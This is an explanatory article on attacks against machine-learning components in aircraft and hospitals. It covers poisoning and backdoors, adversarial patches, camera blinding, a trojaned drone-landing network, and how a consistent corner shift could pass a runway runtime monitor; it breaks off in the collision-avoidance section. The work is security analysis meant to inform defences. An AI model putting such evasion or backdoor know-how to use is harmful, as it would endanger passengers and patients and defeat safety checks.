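# Cyber-attacks on AI in aircraft and hospitals

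## Learned components, deliberate attacks and why safety figures do not cover them

A learned component is a part of a system that engineers trained on data instead of programming with explicit rules. Most are neural networks, which are mathematical functions with thousands to billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs match a large set of examples. Aircraft makers and hospitals are beginning to use learned components for work that people or hand-written software used to do. Attackers can sometimes deliberately cause these components to fail, but the failure rates engineers use to show that an aircraft is safe do not account for such attacks.

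In aviation, learned components mostly interpret sensor data. *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning* (Vidot, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a survey from Airbus and the University of Toulouse, lists vision-based navigation, obstacle sensing, speech-to-text and predictive maintenance among the candidate uses. The standard example is a network that finds a runway or another aircraft in a camera image, though regulators are still working out how to certify one. Another use is collision avoidance. Airliners carry a system called TCAS, which queries the transponders of nearby aircraft, predicts whether two paths will cross and advises the crews how to manoeuvre (Habler, Bitton and Shabtai, 2022, *Evaluating the Security of Aircraft Systems*). Engineers have designed a successor family, ACAS X, and researchers have trained neural networks to choose the advice for ACAS Xu,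 the version for unmanned aircraft.

In hospitals, learned components look for signs of disease in scans, estimate which patients are about to deteriorate, and help to set doses of drugs such as insulin. Large language models, which are networks that have learned to continue text, draft clinical notes. A doctor usually reviews a scan reader's output before it affects the patient's care, but an automated insulin pump can change a dose without anyone approving it.

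These components also lack the traceability that certifiers expect. In ordinary avionics software, every line of code must trace back to a written requirement. As Vidot and colleagues point out, nobody can write down all the ways a runway may look across weather, light and sensor quirks, so developers collect millions of images and use them as the specification. After training, no single weight corresponds to any requirement. Much of the evidence that the component works therefore comes from its score on test data, which is an average over inputs that no attacker chose.

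### Where an attack enters

Security engineers begin with a threat model, a statement of who might attack, what the attackers can reach or change, and what they want. For learned components, the threat depends largely on where the attacker gets in.

In data poisoning, an attacker corrupts the training data so that the finished model misbehaves. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, distinguishes poisoning that degrades a model's performance overall, which routine performance figures usually reveal, from targeted poisoning, which changes the answer on a few chosen cases. A backdoor, or trojan, is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present in the input, so tests without the trigger do not reveal it. To exploit a backdoor planted through the data, the attacker must corrupt the training set and later get the trigger into the working system's input.

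Attackers can also get in through the model file. A hospital supplier that builds on another developer's pre-trained network inherits whatever that developer put into it, and an intruder can alter the weights later. Winder, Jubinski and colleagues (2021) count tampering during operation as a separate type of attack in *Odyssey*, a report from the US research organisation MITRE.

Most research concerns attacks on the input. In an evasion attack, the attacker alters an input so that a trained model gives a wrong output; researchers call the altered input an adversarial example. Two related attacks need no flaw in the model. Spoofing means sending false signals that a receiver accepts as real, and false data injection means feeding a device well-formed but untrue readings, often through another device it trusts. Even a perfect model will give bad advice if false signals report an aircraft that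 does not exist. Winder and colleagues add the sponge attack, an input that takes abnormally long to process, which is itself a failure when an answer has a deadline.

Language models give attackers an entry point that older software lacks. They receive the user's request and the documents they work on as the same kind of text, so they may follow an instruction in a document as if it came from the user. Planting such instructions to override the user's is called prompt injection.

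Finally, an attacker can target the surrounding network. An intruder who encrypts a hospital's servers disables its learned components along with everything else, even without knowing they exist. NIST leaves such attacks to conventional cybersecurity. Aircraft designers divide onboard networks into domains for flight control, airline information and passengers, but Habler and colleagues note that some gateway components serve more than one domain, so the separation is incomplete.

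### Evasion as a formula

Write f for the model, x for an input (a picture, say, as a long list of brightness values) and e for a limit on how much the attacker may change. The attacker's problem is then:

given x and e, find d with |d| ≤ e such that f(x + d) ≠ f(x).

Here d is the change, with one number for each value in x. Its size, |d|, is commonly measured as the square root of the sum of the squares of those numbers, or as the largest change to any single value. In a targeted attack the condition becomes f(x + d) = t, where t is a wrong answer the attacker chooses.

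An attacker who has the model's weights can find d by calculating how a change to each input value would affect the output, then changing the input in the most damaging direction. An attacker without the weights can query the model and learn from its outputs, which according to NIST typically takes fewer than a thousand queries. They can also train a substitute model, attack that, and try the result on the real one.

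The formula does not refer to the correct label, so if f(x) was wrong, a change that satisfies the formula might correct it. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples*, compare this definition with two that do refer to the correct label. They conclude that all three are nearly equivalent when the model is accurate and the change is too small to alter what the picture shows.

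The small limit e is more doubtful. Researchers adopted it because imperceptible changes are striking, but a real attacker need not be subtle. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) found no compelling example of a real product whose attackers would need to make an indistinguishable change. In collision avoidance, the natural limits are physical. *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (2018) sets a range for each input, such as 0 to 500 mph for an intruder aircraft's speed, and lets the attacker pick any value inside it.

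### One billionth of the input space

Suppose a runway detector errs on only one billionth of the inputs it could receive. If inputs arrive at random, the chance that any one of them causes an error is 10⁻⁹, and a detector that made one independent judgement per flight hour would fail about once in a billion hours. But an attacker chooses inputs deliberately. If the attacker can find an input that causes an error and present it to the detector, the detector fails with probability 1, however rare such inputs are.

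Whether E is within reach depends on how far away it lies, and a theorem in geometry limits that distance even when E is tiny. A colour photograph of a million pixels has three million values between 0 and 1. Adding random noise with a standard deviation s of 0.1 to each value moves the picture a distance of about s√n, where n is the number of values, which comes to 173. Suppose that one noisy copy in a billion makes the model err. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) applies the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which shows that if a share m of the noisy copies (less than half) are errors, the median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error is at most −s·Φ⁻¹(m). Here Φ⁻¹(m) is the point on a standard bell curve below which a share m of the curve lies. For one billionth, that point is about six standard deviations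 below the middle, so at least half of the noisy copies lie within about 0.6 of an error, nearly 300 times less than the distance the noise moved them.

This is because random noise spreads across three million directions, almost all of them irrelevant to the mistake, while an attacker puts the whole change into the one direction that leads to it. The bound holds for any model and any shape of E.

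Real networks behave much as the geometry suggests, at least at measurable error rates. Ford and colleagues took an image classifier and a photograph of a panda, and added noise that moved the picture a distance of about 31. The classifier labelled one noisy copy in a thousand a miniature poodle. A deliberate search found a change of size 0.19 that caused the same error. However, the theorem covers only noise around a given picture, and the images an aircraft camera records do not vary that way. *Adversarial Spheres* (2018) proves a similar link between error rate and distance, but for the artificial case of points on a high-dimensional sphere. When Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues checked real photographs, they found that each class of image occupies a far smaller and more concentrated region than most such proofs assume, so the proofs do not carry over directly. Yet when they shrank the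 same photographs to a series of sizes and attacked each version, the larger versions needed smaller changes, an effect that is well established but not yet explained.

Even without an attacker, the meaning of "one billionth of the inputs" depends on how often each input occurs. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (2022) warns that developers can never fully characterise this distribution for a complex system, and that a measured failure rate may rest on the assumption that all inputs are equally likely. An attacker who chooses the inputs replaces the distribution with a different one.

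### Two channels and one cause

Aviation's safety targets come from a scale that ties the severity of a failure to how often it may occur. The US Federal Aviation Administration sets out this scale for large airliners in *System Design and Analysis* (2024).

| Severity | Example of the effect | Allowed average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | On the order of 10⁻³ or less |
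| Major | Significant loss of safety margin, possible injuries | On the order of 10⁻⁵ or less |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people | On the order of 10⁻⁷ or less |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually the loss of the aircraft | On the order of 10⁻⁹ or less |

The limit for catastrophic failures, one per billion flight hours, dates back to Concorde. In the 1960s the British authority assumed one severe accident per million flight hours and attributed a tenth of those to aircraft systems, which gave 10⁻⁷. It then assumed that systems could cause a catastrophe in up to a hundred separate ways and divided the allowance equally among them, which gave 10⁻⁹. This limit was meant for "statistically controllable" hazards, a phrase the FAA still uses. Worn bearings and failing circuits qualify because they occur at some rate, but an attacker's decision to attack has no such rate.

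Nobody can confirm a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour by testing, because by the usual statistical rule it would take about three billion failure-free hours to show it with 95% confidence. Engineers therefore calculate the figure from the failure rates of a system's parts. *The Concept of an Autonomic Avionics Platform and the Resulting Software Engineering Challenges* (2021) puts a realistic hardware failure rate at about one in 100,000 hours, far above the target, so designers install redundant channels. If two channels each fail once in 100,000 hours, and independently, the chance that both fail in the same hour is 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻¹⁰, ten times lower than required.

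Multiplying the two channels' failure rates is valid only if the channels fail independently. If one failure in a thousand has a cause that affects both channels, such as a shared power supply, the joint rate rises to about 10⁻⁸, ten times the target. Engineers call the failure of several safeguards from one cause a common-mode failure. If one false signal or altered scene fools both channels, every successful attack makes both fail, and the 10⁻¹⁰ figure no longer applies. The risk from attacks then depends on how many succeed. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would log 90 million hours in 30 years, so one catastrophic attack in that time would put the fleet at roughly eleven times the allowed rate.

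Redundant learned components are unusually prone to failing together. Two copies of one network make identical mistakes. Using two different networks is safer, but less so than their separate training suggests, because attacks made for one model often work on another. NIST describes single perturbations that mislead networks of different designs on most images. A second channel helps more when it relies on a different physical signal and on ordinary code. Every aircraft of a type may also run the same model, in which case an attack discovered against one exposes the whole fleet.

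In its guidance, the FAA treats any set of failures as a single failure if the manufacturer cannot show that they are independent, and it allows no single failure to be catastrophic, however improbable. That rule would seem to cover two channels that one input can fool. But the same guidance excludes sabotage and other intentional acts from the external events that a safety analysis has to consider.

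*Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (2023) works through a failure budget for a learned runway detector, rating a missed runway as major and allowing one miss in 10,000 approaches. About 30,000 test approaches without a miss would support that figure, a feasible number to fly. Those tests would cover the weather and lighting on those days, but not anything an attacker might do to the runway or the camera. Even leaving attacks aside, there is no broadly accepted technique for determining the failure rates of learned components, according to *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (2023).

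### What makes a rare attack plausible

Past frequency is a poor guide to how likely an attack is, because a record of zero may mean that the attack is impossible or that nobody has yet published how to do it. An assessor can still consider what an attacker would need to carry out a particular attack.

Access is the first thing to assess because it rules out the most attacks. Habler and colleagues sort the capabilities of an attacker on aircraft into access, position, knowledge and material. Position matters a good deal when the target is moving, because a transmitter has to be within range and a painted marking has to be in the camera's view. Skill depends partly on what the attacker knows about the model. An attack that requires the weights of a proprietary network needs an insider or a well-funded team, unless a substitute model will work. An attack also takes equipment and time, and carries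 the risk of a failed attempt.

Whether an attacker has a motive to fool a model depends on what other attacks are available. Gilmer and colleagues discuss the much-studied idea of putting subtle marks on a stop sign so that self-driving cars misread it. Knocking the sign over is easier, requires no knowledge of machine learning and always works. Similarly, a criminal who wants money from a hospital has little use for a doctored scan if locking the hospital's computers pays better. Someone who wants a particular patient misdiagnosed, however, has a reason to alter the scan subtly.

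The chance that an attack goes unnoticed affects how well attackers are deterred and how much harm they do. A crew that sees its instruments disagree can stop trusting them, but a patient can receive a slightly wrong dose for days before anyone notices. An attack that looks like an ordinary malfunction may never appear in the statistics.

Attacks seen in the field support the view that attackers prefer simple methods. NIST cites ID.me, a face-recognition service that several US states used to check benefit claims. In the second half of 2020, ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool it with masks, deepfakes and pictures of other people. Researchers also examined 4,600 web pages that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images rather than use the optimisation methods of the research literature.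 Both groups of attackers had an obvious way to profit and could try again after each failure. Few people can practise on an airliner, so these figures are of little use for predicting how often aircraft will be attacked. They do suggest that assessors should consider crude methods before sophisticated ones.

Aviation authorities rate attack risk on their own scales. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026) covers the security part of a manufacturer's application.

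### Safety assurance and security assurance

Assurance means the planned activities and evidence that justify confidence in a system. Safety assurance covers faults, mistakes and bad weather. Aviation grades its rigour by development assurance level, from A for functions whose failure would be catastrophic to E for those whose failure would have no effect on safety. Security assurance covers people who want the system to fail, and its levels grade how rigorously engineers must develop and test a protection against them. ARP 4761 covers safety assessment, and a separate document, DO-326, covers airworthiness security.

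A bearing's failure rate does not change because someone has read about it, but a defence can lose its value as soon as a better attack appears. This has happened often. Gilmer and colleagues counted 18 proposed defences that later work showed to be weaker than their inventors had reported. Passing a test against known attacks is therefore weak evidence that a system will withstand new ones. Formal verification gives stronger evidence by proving mathematically that no d within the limit e changes the answer for a given x. Because the proof covers every d within that limit, it holds even when an attacker chooses d. It does not cover any d beyond the limit, and NIST lists the cost of verification and its difficulty with large networks among the obstacles.

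Protecting a model against attack can make it less safe in ordinary use. Adversarial training, in which developers add attacked examples with correct labels to the training data, makes a model harder to fool but usually somewhat less accurate on clean inputs. It might cause more accidents than it prevents in a runway detector that few people could ever attack. Gilmer and colleagues make this point about stop signs, and it seems right unless the threat model includes an attacker whose best available option is a small change to the input.

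Some safeguards help against both random errors and deliberate attacks. A runtime monitor is a separate check that rejects or flags doubtful inputs or outputs during operation, and a safety net is a simpler function that takes over when the learned component cannot be trusted. The 2023 runway example uses conventional safety layers to bound and monitor the model's output. A monitor is useful against random errors if it catches most of them. To work against an attacker, it must also use information that the attacker has not tampered with. A monitor that relies on the same camera as the detector may accept the same false runway.

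## Cameras that detect aircraft and runways

Daedalean, a company in Zürich, makes two camera systems that warn pilots about nearby traffic. PilotEye, developed with the American avionics maker Avidyne, is for aeroplanes, and Ailumina Vista is for helicopters. Both use a neural network to detect objects in the camera image. Daedalean is also developing a system that uses a camera to guide landings, and an error in that system could steer the aircraft off course.

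### From the camera to the pilot

PilotEye runs Daedalean's network on an Avidyne computer and shows the result on an Avidyne flight display, according to Future Transport News' *Artificial Intelligence for Flight Control and Situational Awareness*. The helicopter version carries its cameras in a pod, and all processing happens on board. Sylvain Alarie, Daedalean's head of engineering, told Sampson, an aerospace-testing journalist, in 2025 that the system scans the sky six times a second and shows the pilot where an aircraft is and roughly how large it is. The pilot then looks out of the window to confirm it.

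The camera is most useful for detecting objects that radio-based systems miss, such as birds, parachutes and the many gliders that carry no transponder. AOPA's *Daedalean PilotEye*, an article from the American pilots' association, describes a network that can identify an object from a few pixels, though less reliably as visibility gets worse. The system also matches the camera's detections with radio reports and marks on the display which aircraft the camera has confirmed. A pilot therefore has two sources of warning about an aircraft with a working transponder, but only the camera for a glider without one, so if the camera system fails, the pilot gets no warning of the glider from either source.

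Daedalean trains the network on the ground, mostly with images from its own flights, then fixes the weights and verifies the network on a separate set of images. Bas Gouverneur, the chief executive, told AOPA, "Given the same input, it will always produce the same output." Certifiers want that repeatability, but it also exposes every unit to the same attack. A camera in flight never records the same image twice, so the attacker needs a change that works across many similar images.

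### Approval has slipped repeatedly

Daedalean and Avidyne want approval at DAL C, the level for functions whose failure the FAA would class as major. Avidyne applied to the FAA in December 2021, and Daedalean's roadmap scheduled approval for 2023. By June 2025 regulators had completed two of their four audits, and a promotional article in AIN, *Situational Intelligence Empowering Pilots, Enabling Uncrewed Flight*, gave the end of that year as the expected approval date for both products. The third audit, due that summer, covers about three quarters of the verification work on the hardware, the software and the model. AIN (2025) reported that Daedalean had applied to EASA, the European regulator, for approval of Ailumina Vista on light helicopters.

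Dubois, in *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, expected EASA to approve runway overrun alerts first and then traffic detection. So far only the overrun alert seems to have been approved. ANAC, Brazil's aviation regulator, announced special rules for neural networks in December 2025 when it approved an Embraer system that warns pilots if the aircraft may not stop before the runway ends. The system's networks are small and frozen, and it uses no camera and cannot operate the controls. Donald (2026), in *Runway Overrun System Approved for Embraer’s E2 Airliner by EASA*, reported that EASA later approved what appears to be the same system.

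*AI Comes to the Cockpit* (Siff, 2026) listed PilotEye among the products still on their way to the cockpit in September 2026. No approval of PilotEye or Ailumina Vista seems to have been announced since. The drone maker Destinus completed its purchase of Daedalean in January 2026 and promised that the civil work would continue (Destinus, 2026). Nothing public links the delays to security. Alarie blamed the delays on novelty, since the authorities had to work out what to ask for as they went along. EASA's general rules for AI are still a proposal, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (AVweb, 2026).

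Companies with more ambitious systems are also still waiting for approval. Merlin, which is developing an automated pilot, reached the third audit stage in August 2026, and its competitor Reliable Robotics is aiming for approval in 2028 (AIN, 2026).

### When the camera steers the aircraft

A pilot responds to a traffic warning by looking out of the window, but an autopilot can act directly on landing guidance, which calculates the aircraft's position relative to the runway. Daedalean's roadmap therefore has two stages, DAL C for guidance that a pilot follows and DAL B for direct control. DAL B is for functions whose failure would be hazardous, so the allowed failure rate drops from about 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁷ per flight hour. The company has worked on landing guidance for years. *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland* (Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues, 2021),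 written for the FAA, is about using a network to land light aircraft automatically.

Daedalean has connected its vision system to flight controls in tests. *Inside Daedalean's push to certify machine learning avionics for the eVTOL era* (Scerri, 2025) reports a 70-nautical-mile helicopter flight without satellite navigation. The aircraft found its position from the terrain and finished with optical landing guidance. AIN also describes tests in which the camera found a landing site marked with a printed square code. The system sent the site's location to the flight management computer, which worked out a new path and flew the landing.

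*Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Katz and colleagues, 2025), a study from Stanford and an Airbus subsidiary, describes one way to calculate an aircraft's position and orientation from an image of the runway. A network first locates the runway's four corners in the image. Software then uses the corners' known real-world locations to find the position and orientation from which they would appear where the network placed them. Each corner provides a horizontal and a vertical measurement, which gives eight measurements for six unknowns, three for position and three for orientation. The team trained on 10,093 runway images and tested on 1,261 others. Average errors were 0.5 to 0.8 pixels, depending on the underlying network, compared with 1.5 to 10.6 pixels for the same networks with a standard output stage.

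Those fractions of a pixel matter because a camera on an approaching aircraft views the runway almost edge-on. Suppose the camera spreads a 60-degree view over 4,000 pixels. At 3 km, one pixel covers about 0.8 m across the runway, but on a normal 3-degree approach it covers about 15 m along it. An attacker who shifts a corner up or down by three pixels misplaces it by about 45 m.

### Patterns in the scene

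An adversarial patch is a printed or painted pattern optimised to make a detector misread the scene around it. The attacker needs a copy of the network, or a good substitute, to design the patch, and a way to put it in view. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for Advanced Air Mobility* (Ghazanfari, Sharifi and colleagues, 2026) lists patches that hide aircraft among the threats to air taxis' cameras. However, most physical experiments with patches have used road signs, people or cars at short range. There is much less evidence for objects seen from a moving aircraft, so estimating what such a camera could resolve would be useful.

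A light aircraft with a 10 m wingspan and a fuselage 1.5 m deep appears about 13 pixels wide to the same camera at 3 km, and its fuselage appears 2 pixels deep. Any fine pattern on its side blurs into an average colour, so ordinary camouflage would do about as well. If the two aircraft close at 120 m/s, the camera gets about 150 scans before they meet. The pattern becomes legible only near the end. At 500 m the fuselage is 11 pixels deep, but only four seconds remain, and a working detector should have warned the pilot long before then.

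The attacker would also have to fly the painted aircraft close to the victim, which is dangerous for the attacker unless the aircraft is a drone. Attackers have a stronger motive to fool cameras on the ground. AIN mentions that Daedalean uses the same traffic detection in a system that watches for hostile drones around sensitive sites, and the people flying those drones want to avoid detection. A method that fooled that system might also work in the cockpit if the two products share a neural network.

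An attacker's main problem on a runway is the camera's shallow viewing angle. The table gives the size in pixels of a 3 m square painted on the runway, as seen by the same camera on a 3-degree approach at 70 m/s.

| Distance to the pattern | Time to reach it | Width in the image | Height in the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 m | 43 seconds | 4 pixels | 0.2 pixels |
| 1,000 m | 14 seconds | 11 pixels | 0.6 pixels |
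| 300 m | 4 seconds | 38 pixels | 2 pixels |

The pattern would have to be about 19 times longer than it is wide to look square from the approach path. Landing software may also reduce the picture's resolution as the aircraft gets closer, so a shorter distance helps the attacker less than the table suggests. Valentin and colleagues gave their network a crop of 224 by 224 pixels and halved the picture's resolution until the whole runway fitted. At 300 m, a runway 45 m wide spans about 570 pixels, so they would halve the resolution twice, leaving the pattern half a pixel high.

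So a useful pattern on a runway would have to be very large, and airport staff and every arriving crew could notice it. Rain, shadow and tyre marks would also change its colours. A helicopter pad is easier to attack because the camera looks down steeply from close range while the aircraft moves slowly, and a rooftop or field may be unguarded. If a printed code marks the pad, the attacker may not need an adversarial pattern. A copy of the code in the wrong place could mislead a detector that is working perfectly, which would be spoofing.

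### Light aimed at the camera

A strong light can saturate part of the camera's image so that the network cannot use it. The attacker needs a clear line of sight and has to keep the beam on a moving lens. This is hardest from the side and easiest from near the end of the approach path, where the aircraft flies almost straight at the light and its direction from the attacker barely changes. Cloud and fog scatter the beam, but they also degrade the camera's image.

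Blinding a camera by saturating its image requires no knowledge of the network, and it mostly removes information instead of replacing it. In landing guidance, the failure is visible because the system no longer finds a runway. In traffic detection it is worse, because a blinded camera and an empty sky can produce the same blank display. The system must therefore give a separate warning when the camera is blinded. Gouverneur told Scerri that the cameras keep working with insects or dust on part of the lens, but that is a much milder problem than a saturated image.

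Low sun affects a camera in much the same way, so ordinary certification already covers part of this attack. Engineers have to show how a system behaves with invalid inputs and degraded sensors, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation*. But an attacker can choose the worst moment, and the light may dazzle the pilot and the camera at the same time.

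### Altered images between camera and network

An attacker who can change the image after the camera has recorded it is not limited by distance, weather or viewing angle. The small, precise changes described in research papers would then work as they do in the laboratory. The attacker would still need one change that fools the network across a stream of images, or a way to compute a new change for each image.

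Tampering with the camera image is difficult because an intruder would need to reach the wiring, the computer or the update process. Daedalean's pod and computer are on the aircraft, and the company tests each software update before maintenance staff install it on the ground. Someone with that access could do simpler things, such as freezing the picture or deleting a warning on its way to the display. A subtle change to the image is mainly useful if the attacker expects somebody to inspect the recordings afterwards. Signed software, tamper-evident equipment and checks that the data arrived unaltered would stop both kinds of attack, even if the network were no more robust.

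### A backdoor in a landing network

An attacker can also act long before the flight, by corrupting the training data. Ahmari, Mohammadi and colleagues (2025), in *An Experimental Study of Trojan Vulnerabilities in UAV Autonomous Landing*, tried this on a network that recognises landing pads for drones. They flew a camera over various pads, extracted more than 5,000 images from the videos, and used 60% of them for training. They added a small 5×5 chessboard pattern to 30% of the training images (at least 900) and gave those images wrong labels. For the network, they retrained parts of VGG16, a public image network.

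The finished network classified 96.4% of the clean test images correctly, but only 73.3% of those with the chessboard. A developer who tested it only on clean images would have had little reason to suspect a problem.

The result is weaker evidence than the two figures suggest. The network still gave the right answer on nearly three quarters of the triggered images, so the trigger did not reliably control it. The paper reports no comparison with a network trained on clean data, so some of the drop may have come from the chessboard covering part of the pad. It also does not state whether the training and test sets shared frames from the same video, which would inflate the 96.4%.

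The team added the chessboard to the image files and did not put one on a real pad. Like a patch, a physical trigger could work on a small pad seen from close above but would be nearly useless on a runway unless it was enormous. A certified product would also be harder to poison on this scale, because the attacker would have to corrupt hundreds of images and their labels inside the developer's own process. Still, the experiment supports the worry that verification could miss a poisoned model. Daedalean has to show that its training and verification images are independent, but independent images would not contain the trigger.

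### Robust training and control of the data

Adversarial training teaches a network on attacked images with their correct labels. If y is the correct label for image x, and d and e are again the attacker's change and its limit, training looks for the weights that minimise

the average over all training examples of [ max over |d| ≤ e of L(f(x + d), y) ],

where L is the penalty for a wrong answer. The developer has to search for the most damaging d for each image, which is expensive. If the search takes ten steps per image, training costs roughly eleven times as much as usual.

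Adversarial training protects a network only approximately, and only against the kind of change the developer trained against. A network trained to resist faint changes across the whole image may still fail against a patch, which changes a few pixels by a lot. Training also cannot protect the detection of some distant aircraft, which may differ from the sky behind them by only a few levels of brightness over a few pixels. If e is larger than that difference, an attacker can erase the aircraft, and no network could detect it from the altered image alone. Adversarial training seems better suited to runways, which are large and have sharp edges, though any loss of accuracy on clean images would reduce a margin for error that is already only a few pixels wide.

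Ghazanfari and colleagues list several other defences. AugMix trains on randomly distorted images, which helps with blur and bad weather, but it does not search for the worst-case distortion. PatchCleanser covers parts of the image in turn, so that at least one mask hides any patch of limited size, and checks whether the answer changes. This works for a large object in the middle of a photograph, but a mask big enough to hide a patch on a distant aircraft would hide the aircraft too.

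Neural Cleanse and STRIP are methods for detecting backdoors. Neural Cleanse looks for an unusually small pattern that pushes every image towards the same answer. STRIP overlays the input with other pictures and flags the input if the answer never changes. Researchers designed both for networks that sort images into categories. Neural Cleanse has little to compare in a network that sorts pads into only two categories, and a network that outputs the coordinates of runway corners has no categories.

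Controlling the data is probably the better defence against backdoors. If a company records its own flights, logs every change to an image or label and limits who can make changes, far fewer people can tamper with its data than if it collects pictures from the web. One corrupted picture could still spread to many training images if the company pastes real pictures of aircraft into other scenes, as Alarie said Daedalean does. Controlling flight data also does not remove a backdoor already present in a public network trained by someone else, and both Ahmari and colleagues and Valentin and colleagues started with such networks.

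### A monitor based on the shape of the runway

Valentin and colleagues also built a runtime monitor, adapting a check that satellite navigation receivers use to spot a faulty satellite. The network reports a location and an uncertainty for each corner. The software finds the aircraft position that best fits these locations, calculates where the corners should appear from that position, and compares the two sets of locations. It divides each difference by the reported uncertainty, squares the results and adds them up. If the total is too large, the system rejects the measurement because no plausible position explains the corners.

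In one of the team's examples, the network placed the far end of the runway 184 m too close. To test the monitor, they introduced a 184 m inconsistency into every validation image, and the resulting totals were clearly different from the normal ones. The reported uncertainties were close to the real errors, though the team suggests increasing them by about 20% before any safety-critical use.

The team tested natural errors and imitations of a natural error, but no deliberate attacks, and there are mathematical reasons to doubt that the monitor would catch a careful one. With eight measurements and six unknowns, only two independent checks remain, and an error passes both if the altered corners exactly match the view from a different aircraft position. Suppose the aircraft is 1 km from the start of a runway 2 km long, and an attacker wants to shift its calculated position 5 m to one side.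 With the camera from the earlier examples, the attacker has to move the two near corners by about 19 pixels and the two far corners by about 6, all in the same direction. Those corners fit a real position perfectly, so the total stays near zero. Valentin and colleagues acknowledge that the monitor gets worse as the errors in the corners become more correlated, and that it cannot detect perfectly correlated errors at all.

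Locating ten runway features instead of four would give twenty measurements and fourteen checks. A random error would then be much less likely to pass, and the attacker would have to move more points at once. But a shift that matches another aircraft position would still pass all fourteen checks.

An attacker might also use an input that makes the network output large uncertainties. Because the monitor divides by the uncertainty, this shrinks the total and hides the error. A simple remedy is to reject any measurement whose uncertainty is too high, but this means losing guidance more often in poor visibility.

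The alarm threshold also leaves an attacker some room. At 30 measurements a second, a 40-second approach involves 1,200 checks. If the designers accept one false alarm in a thousand approaches and treat the checks as independent, each check may raise a false alarm about once in 1.2 million times. If each check tests two independent errors, measured in standard deviations, the threshold for the sum of their squares is about 28. An inconsistency of up to 5.3 standard deviations would therefore pass, or around five pixels if the typical uncertainty is about one pixel. Consecutive images are not independent, so the true threshold could be lower, but the trade-off between false alarms and missed attacks would remain.

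The monitor would probably still catch a crude attack. If a patch dragged one corner out of place, or a bright light hid the far end of the runway, the corner positions would usually no longer fit a runway's geometry. An attacker who can alter the image inside the aircraft and knows how the monitor works could choose eight numbers that are consistent with each other. A false runway of the right proportions, marked out beside the real one, could also produce consistent numbers. Marking one out at full size would require construction work, but false markings on a helicopter pad might take a few minutes.

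### Instruments and the pilot

Detecting a consistent false position requires information from outside the image. A radio altimeter measures height above the ground, and at airports with an instrument landing system, its radio beams give the correct path. Satellite navigation gives a position, but an attacker can spoof that too. Inertial sensors, which track the aircraft's motion, can reveal a sudden jump in the calculated position but are less useful against a slow drift.

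These instruments are less helpful when the error is small. According to AIN, standard satellite approaches have a horizontal error of more than 5 m, so a cross-check against satellite navigation would probably miss the 5 m shift in the example. That shift may be harmless on a wide runway, but it could put the aircraft over the edge of a small rooftop pad.

The system also has to cross-check its sources before combining them. Alarie described software that fuses satellite and visual measurements into one position. If it simply averages them, a false visual position shifts the result partway toward the error and hides the disagreement. A safer design compares the two first and raises an alarm if they differ by more than their known errors allow. Daedalean also promotes visual navigation for flights on which satellite signals are jammed or spoofed, but on those flights the comparison with satellite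 data, the most useful one, is unavailable.

The pilot is the last check on a system at DAL C. A pilot can dismiss a false traffic warning by looking out of the window, but a glider the system misses is much harder to catch, because the system exists to find what pilots overlook. Pilots may also scan less carefully once they trust the display. Daedalean put outside pilots through increasingly difficult scenarios in a simulated Robinson helicopter to test whether its display helps or distracts them. Alarie did not mention any scenario in which the system had been attacked.

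During a landing in clear weather, the pilot can see if the aircraft is heading for the wrong place, unless the false scene also fools the pilot. Alarie expects the makers of electric air taxis to eventually remove the pilot to free the seat for a paying passenger, which would also remove this check. A pilotless air taxi that lost satellite navigation on its way to a rooftop would have only its altimeter and inertial sensors to compare with the camera.

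## Collision avoidance and false radio signals

Airliners rely on radio to avoid each other. Controllers on the ground keep them apart, and if that fails, the Traffic Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) tells the crews to climb or descend. Mid-air collisions involving a jet transport now happen about once in 650 million flight hours, nearly a hundred times less often than in 1970 (Katz, Moss and colleagues, *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, 2025). TCAS does not use machine learning. Researchers have trained neural networks to do the same job for its successor, and have proved mathematically that some of these networks give the right advice. The proofs assume the radio signals are true, but anyone with suitable equipment can send false ones.

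### From a radio reply to an advisory

TCAS queries the transponder of each nearby aircraft every five seconds, or every second if the aircraft looks threatening. The reply carries the other aircraft's identity and altitude. TCAS calculates the distance from the time the reply takes, allowing about 6.7 microseconds per kilometre for the round trip. It also estimates the direction from how the signal reaches its antenna, but much less accurately.

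Successive distances give the closing speed, and then

time to closest approach ≈ distance ÷ closing speed.

Two airliners 15 km apart and closing at 450 metres per second would reach their closest approach in about 33 seconds. If that time and the predicted miss distance are both small enough, TCAS first issues a traffic alert, which tells the pilots where to look. If the danger grows, it issues a resolution advisory, which tells them how to manoeuvre. Resolution advisories usually come 15 to 35 seconds before the closest approach.

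TCAS chooses an advisory by projecting a standard climb and a standard descent, allowing five seconds for the pilot to react before each. It picks the direction that leaves more vertical space, then the gentlest manoeuvre in that direction that leaves enough. With 30 seconds to go, a descent at 1,500 feet per minute (25 feet per second) can last at most 25 seconds and cover about 600 feet.

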